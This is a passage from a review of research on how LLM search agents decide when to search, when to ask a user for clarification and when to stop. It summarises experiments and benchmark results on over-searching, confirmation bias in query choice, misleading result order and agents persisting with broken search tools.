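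Part of the difference between models comes from their company's instructions about when to search. Amani and colleagues took published copies of these instructions for three OpenAI models and swapped them between the models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 instead of 140. The model mattered more than the instructions, since o4-mini still searched over three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat when both had the same instructions.

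The value of a search also depends on which chatbot runs it, because two agents that both search may read very different evidence. In the donated conversations, Claude sent one query at a time and read the results before writing the next, while the other three chatbots often sent several at once. Later queries tended to be more specific, with added dates, places or names. A query returned about 14 pages on ChatGPT and five on DeepSeek. Ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent on both but never appeared in Claude's results, and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu was prominent only on DeepSeek.

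### Searches that agents should have made

Wu, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure both errors. They tested Search-R1 and a similar model, R1-Searcher, on questions that require several facts, and split each model's work into steps. They counted a search step as over-searching if the model gave an equivalent answer when told to use only its own knowledge and what it had already read. This was true of 27.7% of Search-R1's search steps and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's. They counted a step without a search as under-searching if its answer differed from one that a stronger model supplied. The rates were 34% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher.

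The second definition is too broad because it counts every wrong answer in a step without a search, including reasoning mistakes that no search would have corrected. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts only cases where the agent answered with insufficient evidence or misused the evidence it had in a way that should have prompted another search.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 to be more decisive. They rewarded a correct answer only if the model had been confident in the wording of its search queries, and they didn't penalize the searches themselves. Over-searching fell from 21.1% of search steps with ordinary training to 19.9%, and under-searching fell from 42.0% of the other steps to 34.7%. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. Their under-searching rate is really an error rate, so some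 of its fall may just mean the model had become better at answering.

Forcing models to search avoids this difficulty. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, places, products and other entities that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did this without search, with a required search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The score is the share of an answer's claims that a language model judged correct. The "at random" column below is an added calculation of the score expected if the model had made the same number of searches but on randomly chosen questions.

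| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses freely | Share searched | Same share at random | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
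| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Mistral clearly searched too little. It never used the tool, and forcing it to would have raised its score by 0.13. GPT-OSS also searched too little, though it sometimes searched when it should not have. Forcing it to search improved 44% of the descriptions it had written poorly or only moderately well from memory, but worsened 32% of those it had written well. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example of how a search can make an answer worse. A web search returned the wrong value for an identifier that the model had remembered correctly, and the system used the wrong value in its calculation. The system also tended to accept a plausible guess from memory without checking it, unless its coordinating model reasoned explicitly first.

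On long research tasks, searching too little accounts for a minority of failures. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes 22.8% of eight search agents' failures to never retrieving the decisive evidence. The share was 29–33% for the agents that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most. More searching might not have helped in the remaining failures, because the agents mostly had trouble keeping track of candidate answers and the conditions those answers had to meet.

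### When stored knowledge is out of date

Searching too little is most dangerous when the world has changed since a model's training. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models on 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, and when it did, it was right 38 times out of 39. On the 152 it didn't search, it gave 20 wrong answers and abstained 90 times, though a search would probably have found the answers. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash can't be interpreted because of faults in how the researchers recorded searches.

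The two selective models decided whether to search partly by the question's wording. They searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as "2025" or "recent", and on 77–82% of those without one. Mistral searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of those without. A homeowner who asks about the heat pump grant "this year" is therefore more likely to get a search than one who asks how large the grant is, although both need the current figure.

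The grant question is probably harder than any in this test. Each news question is about a fact from a single article, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi on a particular day, so a model will often have no old answer to recall. For the grant question, the model recalls a figure that used to be correct, and nothing in that memory indicates that it is out of date.

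### Can agents search rationally?

Xie and colleagues conclude that their remedies don't fix models' "fundamental inability to search rationally". Their main evidence is that cost grows faster than accuracy, but a search can raise the average cost of a correct response and still be worth making. GPT-4o-mini gave about four more correct responses per hundred questions with search than without. If it searched as often on all the questions as on those it got right, it made about 83 searches per hundred questions, which cost 41 cents at the price the researchers quote. That is around ten cents for each additional correct response, which is well worth paying when the answer is for a grant application but not when it only settles a casual argument.

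Wu, Lee and colleagues' results bear on the claim more directly. GPT-OSS got almost three-quarters of the benefit of searching on every question with only 30% of the searches, and scored well above the 0.66 expected from random choices. Qwen3-30B-A3B also beat chance. Both models can therefore pick out many of the questions on which a search will help. GPT-5.5 did no better than chance, but it had little to gain, because searching on every question raised its score by only 0.01. The gap between its score of 0.85 and the hindsight score of 0.94 also overstates how much it could have gained by choosing better when to search. The hindsight score takes the better of two answers to each question, and two answers from the same model would differ somewhat even if search had no effect.

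The models do much worse at deciding how much to search overall. In hindsight, the best share of questions to search was between 39% and 61% for each of the seven models, but their actual shares ranged from 0% to 100%. Wu, Lee and colleagues found that a model's internal activations often contained the information needed to decide better. They trained a small classifier to predict from these activations whether the model could answer well without help, and for most of the open models its predictions were more accurate than the model's own statements. Using the classifier to control when Mistral searched raised the share of entities it searched for from 0% to 73%, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

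## Choosing what to ask and what to test

An agent's search query limits what it can find. Suppose the homeowner's agent remembers a grant amount and searches for that amount with "heat pump grant". The search engine will favour pages that contain the amount. If the amount has since changed, most of those pages will be out of date, and the agent will read several sources that match what it remembers. A search for "heat pump grant rate change Scotland" could have found the new amount. The first query is a poor test of the remembered amount because it would return much the same pages whether or not that amount was still correct.

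### The 2-4-6 task

In a 1960 psychology experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. After each proposal, they learned whether it fitted. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might propose 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. But the hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 8, 10, 12 fits both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 distinguishes between them because it fits only the true rule. If the two rules seem equally likely, 8, 10, 12 has an expected information gain of zero, while 1, 2, 3 has a gain of one bit.

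*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a triple compatible if it fits the player's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't. It reports that six of Wason's participants announced the right rule on their first try, and that 21 eventually did. The six had proposed 1.79 incompatible triples for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for the others. The task became a standard demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than evidence that could refute it.

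Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that much of this behaviour reflects a general strategy of testing positive cases, where the hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers going up by two", a player who guessed "numbers going up by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have received a no and learned that the guess was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have taught the player nothing, because both the guess and the rule exclude it. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise notes that players can solve Wason's task without setting out to disconfirm their guesses.

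Searching for a claim in its own words is a positive test. This is often sensible, because the search can also find a page that corrects the claim. It fails when the contradicting page uses different words, for example when the page announces the new grant amount without mentioning the old one.

### Language models looking for a rule

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the task into a game of 45 rounds. In each round, a model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits. Every starting triple fits at least four plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive with negative and include a multiple of three. The researchers tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 80 games each. Three of the models played both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for eleven configurations in total.

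All eleven models proposed more compatible triples than incompatible ones, with a ratio of incompatible to compatible triples between 0.14 and 0.72. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often, but the ratio was not the only factor. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way.

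Two instructions that psychologists developed for people helped some of the models. With Think-in-Opposites, the player takes one property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. With Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't, and gets two neutral labels instead of yes and no. Jhaveri and colleagues report that these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but going by their results for each model, those averages cover only the six configurations with reasoning. Without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

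Training can also teach the habit. Qwen3 models fine-tuned on tests they had proposed under Think-in-Opposites succeeded more often than before, even without the instruction. They also improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though giving untrained models the instruction worked better. In another test, models could retry competition mathematics problems up to five times after a wrong answer. The trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the untrained version. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

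### A wrong suggestion from the user

An agent on the web can favour a hypothesis at three stages: when it writes its queries, chooses which results to open, and decides what the documents show. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) separates these stages using 1,000 synthetic worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so models can't answer from memory. A keyword search returns up to three snippets, and a second tool opens a document in full. Every tool call counts towards a fixed limit. Ten models faced the same questions and documents under different starting conditions, usually in 200 worlds per comparison.

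One set of questions asks who wrote an invented work. Three firsthand records from the time name the true author, while three later documents name someone else. In one condition, the user also says who they believe wrote it, naming the wrong person, but adds that they aren't sure and asks the agent to check.

The table compares this condition with the same question asked without a suggestion. Counter-evidence means the documents that name the true author. The first three result columns are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did slightly better with the wrong suggestion. The last two columns show how often a model that had opened counter-evidence still gave the wrong name.

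| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Wrong after opening it, no suggestion | Wrong after opening it, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% | 25% |
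| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison. Opus 5 and the two Sonnet models showed no detectable loss.

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When the request suggested the wrong name, the share of Luna's queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79%, and a keyword search engine returns documents about that person for such queries. Luna may have been looking for support for the suggestion or just copying the name from the request, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A search engine that matches meaning instead of words might have done less harm.

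Qwen3-Next retrieved counter-evidence in 66% of trials but opened it in only 26%. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku still opened it in most trials but gave the wrong name more often after doing so.

A correct suggestion from the user raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, so suggestions would help Luna on average if more than about 59% of them were right. But these users had asked the agent to check their suggestions, and searching mainly for the suggested name doesn't do that. The models' accuracy changed much less, by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, when they had to state their own hypothesis before searching. This could mean that the user's authority matters more than having a hypothesis at all. It could also be because an agent guessing about invented people would rarely come up with the wrong author's name.

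### Why opening more evidence did not always help

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, with the wrong suggestion still in place. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. It raised Sol's accuracy by 40.0 points, Luna's by 30.0 and Qwen3-Next's by 23.0. The rate at which each of them opened counter-evidence rose by a similar amount, so these three had not been opening the documents they needed.

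GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It was already opening those documents, so the instruction presumably changed how it weighed them. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points. It mainly struggled to judge between documents that disagreed, and more reading doesn't solve that. The instruction may even have backfired, because an agent that has settled on the true author must then look for evidence against that answer, and the later documents supply it.

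The other instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. It helped Luna and Sol only about half as much, probably because it doesn't help when a candidate never appeared in the results. Qwen3-Next barely improved with it, and MiniMax lost 12.5 points.

### The document at the top of the results

The order in which results appear can also lead agents to start by pursuing a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions such as who directed an invented symposium in 2003. In each world, three documents named the right person and two named the wrong one. The first page of results always contained one right, one misleading and one irrelevant document, and only the order of the right and misleading documents changed. The agent had three tool calls in total.

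Agents gave the wrong name more often when the misleading document came first. The increase was 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, 26.0 for Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax, and the other five models with reliable results fell within that range. When the researchers instead supplied the full text of all five relevant documents at once, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, where it made a difference of 7.5 points.

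Order therefore seems to matter more when an agent has to find the evidence itself. But the agents that received everything at once also had better evidence, which may explain some of the difference. They could see that three documents supported one name and two supported the other. An agent that used its three calls to search once and open both relevant results had one document on each side, and so had good reason not to choose. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, which is much of the reason its effect was small. When the misleading document came first, it named someone in only 17 of 198 trials, but at least 15 of those answers were wrong.

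Opus 5 and MiniMax went wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58, but did in about 40% of the rest. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents could exceed the limit by sending several calls at once, and the effect on Opus 5 was 7 points. It rose to 36 when the researchers enforced the limit on every call, while most other models changed much less. So although Opus 5 resists a user's wrong suggestion, it is vulnerable to a misleading first result when it has little room to read further.

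### A history of dead ends

During a long search, an agent's earlier searches stay in its context, and it may keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Xiao and Yu gave some agents an invented history of ten searches that pursued the wrong people, and gave others a neutral history of the same length and format, with searches about unrelated people. They then checked whether any new search returned mostly documents leading to the answer.

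Without a history, all nine models tested found that route every time. (Fable 5's safety filter rejected the invented histories.) Qwen3-Next found it in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead ends. The history's length therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the dead ends for the other 63.5. The dead ends lowered the success rates of seven other models by 3.6 to 17.4 points and did not lower MiniMax's.

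Xiao and Yu relate this to the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. But the models behaved much the same whether the prompt described the earlier work as their own or someone else's, so a sense of investment is an unlikely explanation. Qwen3-Next may simply have been following the prompt, which told agents to continue from where they had left off, and the failed searches offered plenty of names to look up next.

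### Questions to another player

An agent can get some information only by asking a person. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a cooperative version of Battleship. A Captain tries to hit four hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board with at most 40 shots and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A Spotter, who can see the ships, answers them. The researchers recorded 126 games between people and had three models play Captain in 54 games each, with GPT-5 as Spotter.

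They scored each question by its expected information gain, allowing for a Spotter who makes mistakes:

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the probability that the Spotter gets the answer wrong, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. When ε is 0.1, a question equally likely to have either answer yields an expected 0.531 bits of information, the maximum. A question with a 10% chance of a yes yields about 0.21 bits, and one whose answer is certain yields none.

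| Captain | Bits per question | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| Program that never asks | none | none | 0 | 0.614 |

The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a Captain finds the ships with fewer wasted shots. The program in the last row always fires at the tile most likely to contain a ship. It did as well without asking any questions as people who asked about eight a game, so the answers are of limited use to a player who can't work out what they imply.

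The weaker models had this problem. When Llama-4-Scout wrote up to ten candidate questions and asked the one with the highest expected information gain, the average gain rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, but its targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When the model asked its own questions and a program used the answers to choose the best shot, the score rose to 0.685. With both aids and a rule for choosing between asking and shooting, the score reached 0.764. Its win rate, based on which of two Captains sinks all the ships on the same board faster, rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5.

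Better questions helped more in Guess Who?, where the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. They raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. When a program also made the final guess, success rose to 72% for Llama-4-Scout and 90% for GPT-4o. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 256 characters, so a player who rules out roughly half the remaining characters with each question should rarely fail. In both games, the method depends on a program that can generate the possible hidden states, which is much harder to build for an open question on the web.

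### Facts that only the user knows

In Battleship, information about any ship helps, but an agent planning for a business has to find the facts that would change its plan. Tang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this, using planning tasks in which an optimization program computes what each missing fact is worth. When four recent models received all the facts at the start, their first plan was impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks, depending on the model. When they had to ask an operator for the missing facts, this rose to 58–98%, with GPT-6.1 Sol doing best at 58%.

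Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions, more than on the smaller ones. It learned 37% of the facts that would change the plan and 39% of the paired facts that sounded similar but wouldn't. The test is strict in one respect. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks whether there are any other constraints learns nothing, though a helpful colleague might well have told it.

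In another respect, real people were less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary language model in the same role. The researchers therefore adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the people. Even without the missing fact, an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong and can revise its plan, which can hide poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, and its first plan failed on 98% of tasks. After up to two revisions, it still failed on 58%.

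Agents often keep searching when only the user can resolve an ambiguity. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. One question refers to a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award". Both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* fit. More searching can confirm that both won awards, but it can't determine which one the user means. An agent that picks the wrong game can continue through the later steps without any sign of a mistake.

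Tao and colleagues compared nine models on 146 ambiguities that all nine had reached. Models that searched and then asked a simulated user got past the ambiguity 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after at most three searches succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more searches succeeded 51.9% of the time, about the same as picking at random between two candidates. This small difference doesn't show that extra searches did harm, because agents probably search longer on harder cases. The advantage of asking is much too large for differences in difficulty to explain. But the simulated user always has a useful clue and asking carries no penalty, so the test can't show when a question is worth interrupting a real person.

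Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked in 55% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 31% and Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 in 23%. Qwen3.6-Max reached too few of the ambiguities to be included in that comparison. It asked only 0.07 questions per task, but almost 95% of them addressed the right ambiguity. Reminding models that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy on the full questions from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the reminder, Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

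## Leaving a failing source and deciding when to stop

After sending a query, an agent must decide how many results to read, when to try another query or source, and when to stop searching. Ecologists have studied a similar problem in animals. A bird feeding in a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, but it eats nothing while it flies to another bush.

In their 1999 information foraging theory, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied this idea to people looking for information. The theory has three parts, as Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) explain in *Information Farming*. "Information scent" refers to the cues that suggest a source's value before anyone opens it, such as titles and highlighted words. For an AI agent, most of these cues come from snippets. The patch model describes how long to stay with one website, database or list of results. The diet model describes which kinds of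 item are worth reading, given what they yield for the effort. For example, a searcher might read only official pages, or might read forums too.

### When to leave a patch

The patch model draws on the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Under the theorem, a forager gains the most per unit of time by leaving each patch when its rate of gain there would fall below the best average rate available across the environment, counting travel time between patches.

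Suppose the first four results of each query yield 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 useful facts, and each result takes one unit of time to read. The table shows how the average number of facts per unit of time depends on how many results the agent reads before sending a new query.

| Results read per query | Facts found | Rate if a new query costs 2 units | Rate if a new query costs 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
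| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 1.90 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

If a new query takes 2 units, the agent should leave after the second result, because the best average rate is 2.00 facts per unit and the third result would yield only 1.5. If a new query takes 6 units, the best average falls to 1.06, so the third result is worth reading and the fourth is not. The agent should read a third result only if a query takes more than 3⅓ units, and a fourth only if it takes more than 16. An agent with a slow or expensive search tool should therefore read further down each list.

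The comparison with animals fails in several ways. One is that some questions depend on a single fact, as when the homeowner asks about a heat pump grant. Related facts are of little use without it and add almost nothing once the agent has it. For a question like this, the agent should compare the chance of finding that fact in the current source with the chance of finding it elsewhere for the same effort.

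Documents also overlap. If ten installers' sites copy the same press release, the second site yields far less new information than the first, so the agent's early results overstate what it will gain by moving on. The theorem also assumes that a patch's yield declines steadily, whereas a search tool can return nothing useful three times and then work again.

The theorem also covers only when to leave a patch. An animal will need food again, so it always moves on to another patch. An agent must at some point stop searching altogether, and it needs the value of information to decide when.

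Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that generative AI is turning people from foragers, who move between sources, into farmers, who grow the information they want by refining prompts. But when an AI agent searches the web for a user, foraging still happens, and the agent, not the user, decides when to leave a source.

### An agent with a broken search tool

A source that has stopped returning anything useful should be the easiest kind to leave. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave such sources. Each question required two facts and came with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which could be searching the library, looking up a keyword in the current article, or submitting an answer.

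The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries. They ran each question under six conditions. The source always worked in one condition and never worked in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last it failed from the third result onwards.

An agent that left at the first bad result would therefore often leave a source that was about to recover. Under this design, a source that has failed once from the start is permanently broken in only one of the four possible conditions. After two failures it is permanently broken in one of three, after three in one of two, and after four it is certainly broken. The agents did not know this schedule, but a sensible agent would still become more willing to give up as the useless results accumulated.

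Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgments of the results separately from their actions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result was useful or useless. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not change the search.

The study tested seven agents. Wherever it recorded their judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the agents did not call everything useless. When one of the two relevant paragraphs first appeared, four of the five models checked called it useful 77–98% of the time, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time. The exception was Search-R1, the small open model trained to use a search engine, which also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments carry little information.

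After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of actions. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled a fact it needed from memory, but it kept searching until it had no actions left.

| Agent | Answered after five useless results | Success unaided | Success when told the limit | Success with an enforced rule |
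|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3% | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 50.1% | not run | 59.8% |
| Search-R1 | 18% | 40.3% | not run | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | up to 55% | 63.2% | not run | 65.3% |

The success columns show averages over all six conditions. Sonnet 5 answered only 100 questions. Most of its judgments were not saved, so its first figure is an upper limit inferred from how often it ran out of actions.

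The agents may have kept searching because they expected it to improve their chances. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models, again on copies of the conversation, how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered now. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but the other two made different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering at once. A sunk-cost effect could explain this persistence, but so could a habit of searching until something intervenes.

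### Telling evidence from the clock

Showing that an agent stops because of the evidence is harder than it looks. If a source fails from the start, the number of useless results always equals the number of steps taken. An agent that always answers at the sixth step will therefore seem to respond to the five failures before it, even if it ignores them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step, a measure they call the time-matched contrast. Suppose an agent has read four results on each of two questions and judged the fourth useless both times. On the first question the other three were also useless, but on the second one of them was useful. An agent that keeps track of the evidence should be more likely to stop relying on the source on the first question. An agent that decides based only on the step number, or waits for the deadline, should be equally likely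 to stop on both.

Unaided, the four general-purpose open models were 2 to 11 percentage points *less* likely to answer in the first case. Some of that is reasonable, because an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on. A statistical model was used to separate this effect from the effect of the useless results. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 points. Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent to show some sensitivity to the evidence. It was 12 points more likely to answer after the longer failure, when the known timing of the failures was used in place of its missing judgments.

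### What instructions changed

The agents may not have known that they could answer without evidence, or that they had a limited number of actions. The original prompt mentioned neither. Zhang and colleagues added such information piece by piece.

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to two of the three smallest models, but the third, Qwen3-8B, began answering too early. When the source was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

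The three smallest models answered much more often when they were told the limit of eight actions, shown a countdown, and warned that an unanswered question counts as wrong. But on a broken source, between 51% and 79% of their answers came at the last action. When the limit rose to 16, their typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many tool calls on a broken source and were no more successful.

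The researchers also added a stopping rule to the prompt, telling the agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only in part, and the other two answered early regardless of what they had seen. Showing the three smallest models a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make them act on it either.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded differently when told that each call would subtract 0.05 points from a score of 1 for a correct answer. It answered almost every question on a broken source, and its overall success on 200 questions was 66.3%, compared with 51.8% unaided. Its stopping still didn't follow the evidence. So an agent can do well on this test without tracking whether its source has failed, as long as it answers before its actions run out. (Changes that reduced formatting errors account for a few points of Haiku's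 improvement.)

### Taking the decision away from the agent

In the last set of conditions, the program that runs the agent applied the five-result rule itself. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program removed the search tools, so the agent could only answer. Success rose for all seven agents, although Sonnet 5's gain of about two points could be due to chance. Doubling the number of actions no longer changed when the rule made the agents answer.

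A large part of the benefit came from making the agents answer at all. Replacing their judgments with random ones containing the same share of "useless" verdicts still produced about three-quarters of the rule's gain for Qwen2.5-7B, about half for Llama-3.1-8B and about a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A simple program that checked how many of the question's words appeared in each result worked about as well as the agents' own judgments.

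The rule's threshold also suits this test, where sources that recover do so after at most three failures. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recovery until after the fifth failure, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%, because it made the agent give up just before the source began to work.

The scoring also matters, because an agent that admitted it couldn't find the answer got no credit, so stopping meant guessing from memory. When forced to answer after five useless results, Haiku was right on 114 of 284 questions, or 40%, and the three smallest models were right about 15–17% of the time. The test didn't penalize wrong guesses. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, as in the earlier grant example, an agent that is right 40% of the time loses an average of 0.20 points per question by guessing. An agent that reported that its search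 tool was broken would serve the homeowner better than one that guessed.

Better still, the agent could use another source. In another experiment, the agents also had a backup search tool that always worked but that the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool was broken, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, typically after a single useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by then on only 17%, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. When the program disabled the broken tool after five useless results, Llama's success rate rose to 22%.

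The main results held up on 300 new questions and on a separate fact-checking task. But the libraries held only ten paragraphs, the failures were artificial, and a paragraph about an unrelated subject is easy to recognize as useless. When the useless paragraphs were on the right topic instead, the agents recognized 84–97% of them as useless and answered after five of them on 2–23% of questions. Real search tools also fail by returning old or partly wrong pages, which the experiment didn't cover. Most of the agents were small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

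### Stopping too soon

Other agents stop searching before they have the information they need. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, which checks each step of an agent's search, in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They applied it to 28,493 searches by versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to train four of these versions to search. A language model judged whether each set of results was clear and contained enough information. An agent counted as overconfident on a question if it answered without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence, and as overcautious if it found such evidence but never answered.

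| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Untrained model, shown examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The trained agents were overconfident on 35.3% of questions overall. The text of the SeekBench appendix instead gives 76.5%, which Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) repeat in *DOGBENCH*, a test of agents that write software documentation. But no trained agent exceeds 46.1% in the SeekBench tables, so 35.3% is more likely to be correct.

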